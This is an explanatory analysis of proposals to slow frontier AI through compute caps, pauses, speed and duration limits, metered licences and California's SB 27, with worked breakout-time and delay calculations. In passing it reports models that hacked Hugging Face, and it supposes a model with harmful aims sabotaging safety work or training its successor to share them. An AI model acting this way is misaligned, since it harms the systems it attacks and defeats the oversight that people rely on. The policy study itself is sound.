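Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that the United Kingdom has a bill with a similar aim. Superintelligence is a level of capability, so British legislators face the same problem of determining, before a system exists, whether it will reach that level.

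### Do arms-control treaties support a numerical cap?

Scher and colleagues cite several arms-control treaties only as evidence that numerical limits are politically and practically feasible, and they accept that a limit on AI might still fail. The history of these treaties supports that claim, but it also shows how states get around such limits.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the closest precedent in form. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, according to Scher and colleagues, but didn't stop it. In 1983 the United States brought the B83 into service, a bomb of about 1.2 megatons that its designers could test at reduced yield. A cap on AI training would be harder to get around in this way because,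 although developers can try out methods on small models, they can't use a large model until they have trained it.

The test ban is a less encouraging precedent for verification. It did not enter into force until 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better ways to measure explosions. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based on seismic estimates of explosive yield that many seismologists thought were too high. Governments could have similar disputes about how many operations were used to train a model, and a training run doesn't produce a shock wave that other countries can measure.

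The 1963 nuclear test ban left underground tests legal because they were hard to detect. MIRI, by contrast, set its limit on unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s even though it thinks inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of that size.

States will sometimes accept limits below what they already have. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the naval powers restricted the size of warships and agreed to scrap dozens of their largest. They then competed in cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number a country could build. AI developers under a training cap would have the same incentive to put their effort into whatever remained legal, such as better methods or more inference.

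Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the other parties could use that time to make sure the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. They might have much less time if a country broke the agreement without giving notice. A battleship takes years to build, but a country that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's training cap in seven hours.

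The best precedent is START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which meant that each had to remove more than 4,000 warheads from service. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and both sides met the limits by 2001. START shows that rivals can agree on large reductions and check that the other side has made them.

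The warhead limit in START was easier to choose, however, because military planners knew roughly how much damage a warhead could do, while nobody can be sure what a developer could achieve with 10^24 FLOP. The treaty could also work despite some cheating, because each side kept thousands of warheads and a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If that is true, a compute cap needs much more reliable verification than START had.

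## How would limits on speed and duration work?

A cap on training compute does little if a violator can finish a run before anyone intervenes. Limits on speed would slow such a run, and limits on duration would control when and for how long developers may use their chips.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100 chips. A speed limit might make it disconnect some of them or slow them all down. A maximum run length of 90 days would let it use every chip but require it to end each training run by the ninetieth day. A pause would bar it from training models between two dates. A metered licence would let it train or run a model for a certain number of hours or operations, after which it would need new permission. A waiting period differs from all of these because it applies only after training.

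### Speed limits and breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. For AI, it is the time a violator would need to complete a forbidden training run with the chips it controls. The formula for training compute gives it directly:

breakout time = capped compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Suppose someone with 16 H100s wants to pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The chips have a combined peak speed of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so at full speed they would need 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days. At 40% utilisation, they would need five years. The same sum works for the higher caps and speed limits in other proposals:

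| Capped compute | Speed limit | Time at full speed | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 731 days | 5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 116 days | 289 days |

Drafters should plan around the full-speed figures, because a violator may have good engineers. Scher and colleagues also get two years for 16 chips, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the two assumptions cancel out.

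A breakout time is long enough only if governments can find a forbidden run and stop it before it finishes. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 100,000 H100s. A government that discovered a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP on its first day would have less than four months to act, and one that discovered it after three months would have less than four weeks. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would give inspectors years, but it would also restrict many more law-abiding companies.

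### The 16-chip rule

MIRI's draft treaty applies its speed limit only to chips that nobody monitors. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to place it in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. The owner could keep using the chips there, under monitoring.

The draft has to define a cluster, because otherwise people could avoid the limit by dividing their chips into small groups. Ten groups of 16 H100s working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay within the limit in the same building, but adding a third would break it. A cluster can also exceed the limit through its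 memory, which makes it harder to spread a training run over many small sites. The draft forbids owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit their limits on training, since a cluster of that size can reach the approval threshold in about a week but needs two years to reach the level at which training is banned. MIRI says that such a long run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it. Few individuals own this many chips, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. The drafters say they might have to lower the limit to eight chips, which would double the time needed to reach the banned level to four years. According to the notes to an earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also gave eight as a clearly safe number.

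One reasonable objection is that a treaty could allow unmonitored clusters larger than 16 chips, since even the largest models so far haven't caused a catastrophe and small clusters would take decades or more to train one. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need about 2,000 years to match it. With 64 chips, it would still take 50 years, even using methods ten times as efficient.

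This argument holds only if the treaty only has to prevent models more capable than today's best. But MIRI's cap is 500 times lower than the compute used for Grok 4, and 64 chips could exceed that cap in six months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the cap, and anyone who accepts a cap of 10^24 FLOP has little reason to prefer a 64-chip limit. The tenfold allowance for better methods would run out in just over two years if efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, so a 64-chip limit would also depend on the treaty's research ban.

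The notes to Article V of the *Tentative Draft* compare its chip rules with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the deal, Iran kept its working enrichment centrifuges at two sites, and Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The drafters conclude that dangerous equipment is easier to destroy when a country keeps it in few places. That is a reason to gather chips into declared data centres, but it doesn't support any particular number of chips.

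The deal also limited how many centrifuges Iran could run, which is closer to a limit on computing speed. American officials said the restrictions kept Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb. They could make that estimate because physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. MIRI has no such figure for superintelligence, so it can calculate only how long a violator would take to reach 10^24 FLOP.

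The two-year figure also doesn't apply to a government that seizes a large declared data centre, since it could then exceed MIRI's cap within hours. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor declared chips well enough.

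Their draft would allow the technical body to limit the speed of declared chips too, but slowing training this way would sacrifice most of a large data centre's capacity. For a run of 10^24 FLOP to take at least 30 days, the whole data centre could compute no faster than about 390 H100s at full speed, so a site with 100,000 chips would lose more than 99% of its capacity. The draft would also let the body restrict the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference, at least with the methods of 2025, so slower connections could hinder training while leaving the chips useful for running models.

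### Limiting the length of a training run

None of the main laws and draft treaties sets a maximum length for a training run. Such a limit would be weak on its own, because developers could still use more chips. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a million perform ten times as many.

Epoch AI has collected the lengths of training runs up to July 2025, and its data show how badly a 90-day limit would have matched the compute behind each model:

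| Model | Year | Length of run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 296 days | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The limit would have banned GPT-4 but allowed Grok 3, which was trained with 17 times as much compute. It would also have banned OpenAI Five, which played a video game and was trained with less than a three-hundredth of GPT-4's compute. A slow run often means that the developer has few chips. In July 2025, LG released a model that had been trained for 133 days with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute.

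Training runs have nevertheless become longer. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at the time, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so a strict limit on duration would slow that growth somewhat. But developers could respond by buying chips faster or by training across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If a developer's own stock of chips grew at that rate, the developer could make up for a halved limit on run length in nine months.

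Developers already have an economic reason not to train for too long. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date. If it starts earlier, the run can last longer, but the company commits itself to older chips and methods. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves a result proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. So:

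g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year

L = 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The uncertainty in these estimates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, the longest frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

The model is only a rough guide to what companies do. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* tested an earlier version and found that two of its assumptions were false and that past data did not support its account of how researchers choose the length of a run. Even so, most past runs were shorter than the limits that version predicted. If the estimate is about right, a legal maximum of a year would change little, while a maximum of three months would mainly push companies towards larger clusters.

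Any such law would also have to define when a run starts and ends. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, so a company could stop after 90 days, load the last checkpoint the next day and call the rest a new run. If the law counted only days on which the chips were busy, the company could split the work among more chips and finish within the allowance. Some developers might keep training a model on new data for as long as customers use it, leaving the run with no clear end.

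A stricter law could count every day of training that any developer has spent on a model and its descendants. That would stop a company from resetting the count, but once a model reached the limit, its developer couldn't fine-tune it to correct a dangerous fault. A limit on total compute handles interruptions better, because a developer can add together the operations from before and after a break, however long it lasts.

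### Pauses

A pause bars developers from training between set dates, regardless of how fast their chips are. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field. No leading lab paused, and no government required one to.

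The letter didn't define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not published how much compute it used for GPT-4, so even a company that wanted to comply would have had to guess where the limit was. Aguirre's plan sets a clearer limit. In the example in his *Appendixes*, the US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The pause would last while officials set up registration and chip controls, and the government could lift it if other countries refused to take similar steps.

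A six-month pause is likely to delay AI by less than six months if research continues. If research triples training efficiency each year, training becomes 1.7 times as efficient in six months, so a developer could match the model it had planned with 58% of the compute. If it also kept buying chips, it could finish even sooner. A pause that covered research and chip purchases would prevent developers from catching up this way, but it would be much harder to check and would cost companies more.

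Rivals may also catch up during a pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, they would probably have a couple of years before others caught up. These figures give a country that fears losing its lead a reason to avoid long unilateral pauses, but they give little indication of how long any country would then need to build superintelligence.

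Supporters of a pause disagree about how it should end. Scher and colleagues want it to last until researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, instead proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). With a fixed date, companies and governments know what they are agreeing to, but the safety research may not be finished by then. Making the end of the pause depend on research results avoids that danger, but some governments would refuse to join for fear that it would never end.

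AI companies began to take short pauses in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. After Anthropic temporarily changed its own pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions. He also complained that companies had not used the extra time to add serious safeguards.

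On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and the company's smaller-scale research continues. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

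Such a small effect is plausible, because several things make up for the lost time. Suppose the pre-training run would have taken 90 days. If training efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research makes training about 13% more efficient, so the same result takes 79 days. If the cluster also grows 2.5-fold a year, six weeks of growth shortens the run to 71 days. Anthropic would then have recovered 19 of the 42 days, not counting any help from the chips that the delay freed for research. The remaining 23 days would matter only if this model would have been the first to have the dangerous capabilities. Another model might have them first, because other companies are still training theirs and Anthropic can also improve its existing ones through post-training.

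A six-week delay by one company does almost nothing to slow the whole industry. It could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix serious weaknesses in its security, since thieves who copied the model would not be bound by the company's rules.

Anthropic has acknowledged that others need to take part. In June it suggested a worldwide mechanism for the leading labs to slow or pause AI development and credibly prove that they had done so. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026) quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company wanted to slow down. The November delay is some evidence against his view, although the estimate of two to three days means that Anthropic gave up little.

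A government could impose a pause on every company in its territory. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with "essentially no further preparation". Officials would still have to decide whether the order covered only pre-training or also the post-training and small experiments that Anthropic's delay does not cover.

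### How fast may a model run?

Limits on training do not restrict how fast a finished model works. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a separate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference. He argues that this limit and his cap on total compute would together probably prevent a runaway. *A Narrow Path* has a lower speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s.

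The effect of either limit depends on whether it applies to one copy of a model, to all copies working together, or to a whole data centre. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. A copy that produces 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of one H100's peak speed.

| Limit | Copies that could run at once if they counted together |
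|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 50,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 500,000 |

A limit on each copy would therefore restrict almost nothing, because a single copy is far below both numbers. A limit on each data centre would restrict a great deal, because companies already have sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have to divide these into at least ten smaller ones under a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. The limit would apply even if a site were only answering separate questions from a million chatbot users, which poses no obvious danger of runaway improvement.

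Aguirre's definition comes closest to a limit on copies that work together. He counts all the computation that could have affected an output. The rate is the amount added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. If 500,000 agents share their findings, one agent's work could affect what another produces, so they count as one system. Two customers' conversations count separately, even if the same data centre handles both. But for a single model running steadily, Aguirre suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation, which would greatly overstate the rate of a chatbot that serves many unconnected users.

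The definition also has a gap, because the count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. A company could run two groups of agents, each just below the limit, and have employees edit each group's results before passing them to the other. Regulators would have to decide how much editing is significant. But people work slowly, so forcing a research system of this size to wait for them would still remove some of the danger that worries Aguirre.

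An operator would have to know which copies of an AI can affect one another and how many chips they are using. Aguirre would require companies to report to a regulator once they reach 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s. At first they would submit good-faith estimates every three months. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the total FLOP and the speed used to produce it. To stay within the limit, an operator would also have to stop a team of agents from starting more copies of itself when demand rose. A cloud company would need to know whether its customers' agents were communicating, as well as how many chips they were using.

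### Metered licences

A metered licence would allow a set amount of training or inference and then expire. Under Aguirre's plan, the chips in a large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue and would stop without it. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chips, though the system could require approval from several parties. An authority could withdraw a dangerous model just by withholding the next permission, whereas a regulator under the EU's AI Act has to order the company to act. The chips would need built-in security to enforce the licence.

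Aguirre suggests metering by time, FLOP or possibly tokens. A licence measured in hours is the easiest to understand, but the amount of computing it allows depends on the number of chips. In one day at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times MIRI's training cap. A licence renewed daily would therefore expire too late to stop a cluster of that size from exceeding the cap, but it would give plenty of warning before a run reached 10^27 FLOP.

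A licence measured in FLOP avoids this problem. If each permission covered 10^23 FLOP, the operator could not reach MIRI's cap without at least ten permissions, however many chips it owned. But the same 100,000 H100s would use up a permission in about 42 minutes, so the governor would need to issue new ones reliably all day. A long failure of its servers could shut down every service the data centre runs.

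Tokens would be a convenient unit for limiting inference, because companies already count them to bill customers, but they are a poor measure of compute. Each token from a model with a trillion parameters takes about a hundred times as many operations as one from a model with ten billion. For training, a licence that limited tokens would encourage developers to build larger models, since they could use more compute within the same allowance.

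Governors would also gain a great deal of power over ordinary businesses. Aguirre admits that this control would look much like nationalising a country's computing power, though he thinks it preferable to a government taking over the most powerful AI software. Longer licences would give governors fewer chances to interfere, but would also let a violator do more computing before the next renewal.

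## Could the law limit a developer's research compute, or delay its use of new models?

A company that obeyed a cap on each training run could still devote most of its chips to research. It could run thousands of small experiments and use AI agents to develop its next model without any single run coming near the cap. In 2026, American researchers and legislators began to propose limits on how a developer divides up its total computing power, mainly through research compute caps and waiting periods.

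More than 1,000 employees of the AI companies helped prompt this work in July 2026 by signing an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A week later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their first proposals for American rules. By December, a bill containing two of the limits they most favoured had reached the California legislature.

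### What SB 27 would require

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would cover only developers with both a model above 10^25 FLOP and over $1 billion a year in frontier research spending, including staff pay. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he didn't name them.

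Compute used for training, experiments and running AI agents that do research would count toward the research compute cap. The waiting period would begin when the developer last changed the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. During that period, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

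The bill, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, still has several blanks:

| Provision | What the bill says | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | Starts on 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Waiting period | Starts on 1 April 2027 | The length |
| Public reports | Cover compute use, model capabilities and staff surveys, with independent checks from October 2028 | The cost of the checks |
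| Fines | Up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The percentage |

The bill's effect will depend on the missing numbers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. A cap of 60% would hardly affect that developer, while a cap of 15% would cut its research compute by more than three quarters.

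The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. Suppose it lasts three months and restarts whenever the model's weights change. A developer that retrains its best model every month could never use the newest version for research, but it could keep an unchanged copy of each version and use that copy after three months.

SB 27 would let a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, adjust the bill's limits without new legislation. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every three months and, from July 2027, could also slow AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets these powers as including speed limits and even absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome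 options, according to a summary of Becker's press release in Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that, in addition to SB 27, legislators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium would be stricter because it would stop this work, while SB 27 would only slow it.

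### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that the US government start with a pause, which it could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. It could then let research resume but require each developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

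The developer would also have to publish nearly all the code and results that its safety compute produced. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether research improved safety or capabilities, which is often a matter of opinion. A company that used its safety allowance to make models more capable would be giving its discoveries to competitors, and outsiders could notice a blatant violation. This is a good solution, but it doesn't suit research that would be dangerous to publish, such as methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The rule would need exceptions for such work, and companies could try to use those exceptions to hide capabilities research.

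The remaining 5% leaves very little room. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the developer's chips are idle, for instance because they are spares or engineers haven't started using them yet. That developer would break the rule even without doing any capabilities research, unless the shares applied only to chips in use.

Larsen and Dean, also at the AI Futures Project, proposed a looser rule in November. Capabilities research could take up to 15% of a developer's compute, and most of the freed compute would go to customers and safety research. They also described how a company could measure its own compute use. It would log the chip type and hours used for every job. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and the company would convert the different chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It would then publish each category's share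 of compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

Larsen and Dean argue that almost any rule for slowing AI would benefit from these disclosures, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on some of its chips and hide what it did with the rest. Companies could also start making them before a law required it. A developer that had slowed down could prove this to its rivals, which might then be more willing to slow down too.

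Lifland and colleagues regard all limits on compute as imperfect substitutes for a limit on risk. Their ideal rule would have independent assessors estimate the danger from each company's work and cap it at, for example, a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that level would run a risk of about 11% over a year. They concede that such estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the rule. A share of compute is much easier to define, although it tracks the danger less closely.

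### How much would a 15% cap slow research?

Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute reduces it about 4.3 times. But if the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute will be back at the old level in about 16 months:

64 ÷ 15 ≈ 4.27

ln 4.27 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.32 years

If the company starts with 100 units of compute, the amounts are:

| Months after the cap starts | Total compute | Research at 15% | Research at 64%, with no cap |
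|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 64 |
| 6 | 173 | 26 | 111 |
| 12 | 300 | 45 | 192 |
| 16 | 433 | 65 | 277 |
| 24 | 900 | 135 | 576 |

A limit set as a share therefore lets research compute grow with the company's total compute. After two years, the company uses about twice as much compute for research as it did before the law, compared with nine times as much without the law. To hold research at 15 units, a regulator would have to cut the permitted share by about a quarter every three months, to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two. The Office of Emergency Services could make these cuts at SB 27's quarterly reviews, but it would have to keep making them over the objections of some very large companies.

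A cap on the share of chips used for research also treats companies unequally. Suppose one company has a million chips and uses 20% of them for research, while another has 250,000 and uses 80%. Each has 200,000 research chips. Under a 15% cap, the first company keeps 150,000 and the second keeps 37,500. The second company could raise its research allowance only by buying chips for other purposes, about 85 for every 15 it wanted for research, and it would need customers to pay for them.

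Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for a period of extremely fast progress in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. A simple calculation, separate from theirs, helps to show when a year is plausible. Assume that a company needs a fixed total of research compute to reach some dangerous capability, and that its compute triples every year. If it would take T years without the cap and T′ years with it, then:

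64 × (3^T − 1) = 15 × (3^T′ − 1)

The delay is T′ − T. It is shorter if research depends less on compute. For example, if the pace of progress rises only with the square root of compute, cutting compute to a quarter halves the pace.

| Time to the capability without a cap | Delay if progress is proportional to compute | Delay if progress rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 5 months |
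| 1 year | 13 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 15 months | 12 months |

The delay in this calculation never exceeds 16 months, because by then growth has made up for the cut. A one-year delay is a reasonable estimate if the capability is at least a year away and research depends heavily on compute. It is too optimistic if the capability is only a few months away, or if researchers can replace missing experiments with better ideas. The calculation leaves out AI's growing help to researchers, which is central to the idea of an intelligence explosion, so it can only check whether the estimate is roughly right.

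Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting. Lifland and colleagues call a delay of about a year quite optimistic for SB 27, which has loopholes and missing numbers.

### How a waiting period works

A cap on research compute has a large effect immediately, while a waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research. Each new model then speeds up work on its successor, and the waiting period interrupts this cycle. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies should wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research.

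Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period is far shorter. Amodei presented it in November as an experiment, and the company can drop it at any time.

The effect of either period depends on how quickly one model follows another. If work on each model could start only when its predecessor was available for research, the time between generations would be:

| Time between models with no waiting period | With 14 days | With 9 months |
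|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.5 months | 21 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 10 months |

These figures overstate the delay, because researchers would keep working with older models while they waited. But a waiting period could still be useful for slowing runaway progress, because it lengthens short cycles proportionally more than long ones. A nine-month wait would make a yearly cycle less than twice as long, but a monthly cycle ten times as long. Anthropic's 14-day period would hardly matter until new generations arrived every month or two.

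A waiting period could also protect research, because a model with harmful aims might sabotage safety work or train its successor to share those aims. Nine months would give testers time to discover such aims before the model could act on them. Fourteen days is enough for a round of tests but probably not for a long investigation.

Lifland and colleagues at first recommended that a government choose either minimum compute shares or a waiting period. By December, they thought that combining a research compute cap with a waiting period, as SB 27 proposes, would work well. The cap would slow research while people still did much of it, and the waiting period would keep slowing it after AI took over the work.

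### Support and opposition

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring SB 27. Becker argues for the bill on the grounds that competition leads companies to neglect their own safety checks. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, he said at a press conference that people at AI companies had told him how frightened they were of the present course. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who has called for predictable pacing, said there that companies skip basic safety practices because none of them will risk falling behind. A legal limit would help, because a company that slowed down would know that its main American rivals had to slow down too.

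Some employees of the companies also welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports it and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will. A commentator who writes under the name Roon worried about the use of fractional compute caps but supported other parts of the bill.

Mowshowitz expects opponents to call the bill regulatory capture that would protect the leading companies from competition. He replies that its main restrictions apply only to those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. This is convincing for a small start-up, which would face neither the cap nor the waiting period, but less so for a company that is about to pass $1 billion in research spending and has few customers. The cap could force that company to cut its research by far more than an established rival with a large business would have to.

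Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but says he would not have supported a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who doesn't expect it soon still has good reason to worry about giving a state agency this much power over research.

Congress could also block the bill. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws on AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft when SB 27 appeared.

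### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues, who want SB 27 to pass, have written the most detailed criticism of it. They worry most about its exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could use these models for AI research without waiting, and might be able to escape the research compute cap in the same way. They think a new model just below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a company could still use during a waiting period of several months.

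That would take very fast progress. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much training compute as the exemption allows. Epoch AI estimates that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would become only about 2.3 times as efficient in nine months, and a 50-fold gain would take more than three years. But progress may now be faster, and developers can improve a small model with little compute by training it on the output of a large one. The bill's ban on using a new model's output might prevent some of this, depending on how courts interpret "materially improve".

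Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would not burden small companies, since the bill covers only very large developers, though it would slightly burden those developers because even their minor models would have a waiting period. Legislators could avoid this by exempting models that are too weak to help with AI research, but someone would have to test for that.

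The same threshold affects which companies the law covers. The $1 billion test counts only spending on research into models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could move work to smaller models until its counted spending fell below $1 billion. A test based on all spending on AI research would be harder to avoid.

A developer might also get around both limits by outsourcing research. SB 27 lets a developer sell access to a new model from the first day, and a start-up below the spending threshold could use that model for AI research without waiting. The start-up's work would not count towards the developer's cap, and the developer could then buy the results or the start-up itself. The threshold limits how much research any one start-up could do, but ten firms that each spent $900 million would do $9 billion of research outside the law. A stronger bill could count research against a covered developer's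 cap whenever the developer paid for it or received the results. It would still be hard to stop a start-up from publishing a discovery that everyone could use.

A company might also label research as customer service. Customers' conversations with a model can become training data for the next one, so the same operations can serve a customer and improve frontier AI. Larsen and Dean would count any compute that improves capabilities as research, even if the work also improved safety. They would also have companies disclose how much of the compute used for customers fed back into capabilities. If a company used 51% of its compute for customers and trained on a tenth of the results, about 5% of its total compute would count as research, which is a third of the allowance under a 15% cap.

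Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot precisely define capabilities research and that many cases are borderline. They argue that the exact line doesn't matter as long as a company cannot get large gains in capability from compute on the permitted side. That is sensible for an auditor who wants to know roughly what a company is doing, but a court deciding whether to fine the company for using 16% instead of 15% would need a more exact rule.

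### Checks, penalties and timing

Companies under SB 27 would have to publish monthly reports on their use of compute, but independent verification would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect. The regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. If a company's compute tripled every year, its research compute under a 15% cap would return to its old level by August 2028, before independent verification began.

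A companion bill, AB 1, might partly fill this gap. According to Newsweek, it would place state-assigned evaluators with large frontier developers and strengthen whistleblower protections. The evaluators would mainly examine safety, but they might notice if a company's research was much larger than its reports indicated. AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, which no current state law allows. Legislators could also bring forward the date for independent checks, although auditors would need time to learn how to do them.

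The penalties could be weak or severe, depending on what percentage of annual revenue legislators fill in. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year, or 0.7% of revenue. If legislators chose 1%, the company could be fined $500 million a day. Only the Attorney General could bring a case, and there would be no criminal penalties. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to stop, which might matter more than a fine to a company that expected to gain billions from breaking the law.

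The bill may also come too late. Lifland and colleagues report that one member of their group puts the median date for a superhuman AI researcher at May 2027, and the others put it later that year. If May is right, limits that began on 1 April would have been in force for only about a month. Even that start would be difficult, since the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White. An ordinary California law takes effect no earlier than the January after it passes, so an April start would require an urgency law, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

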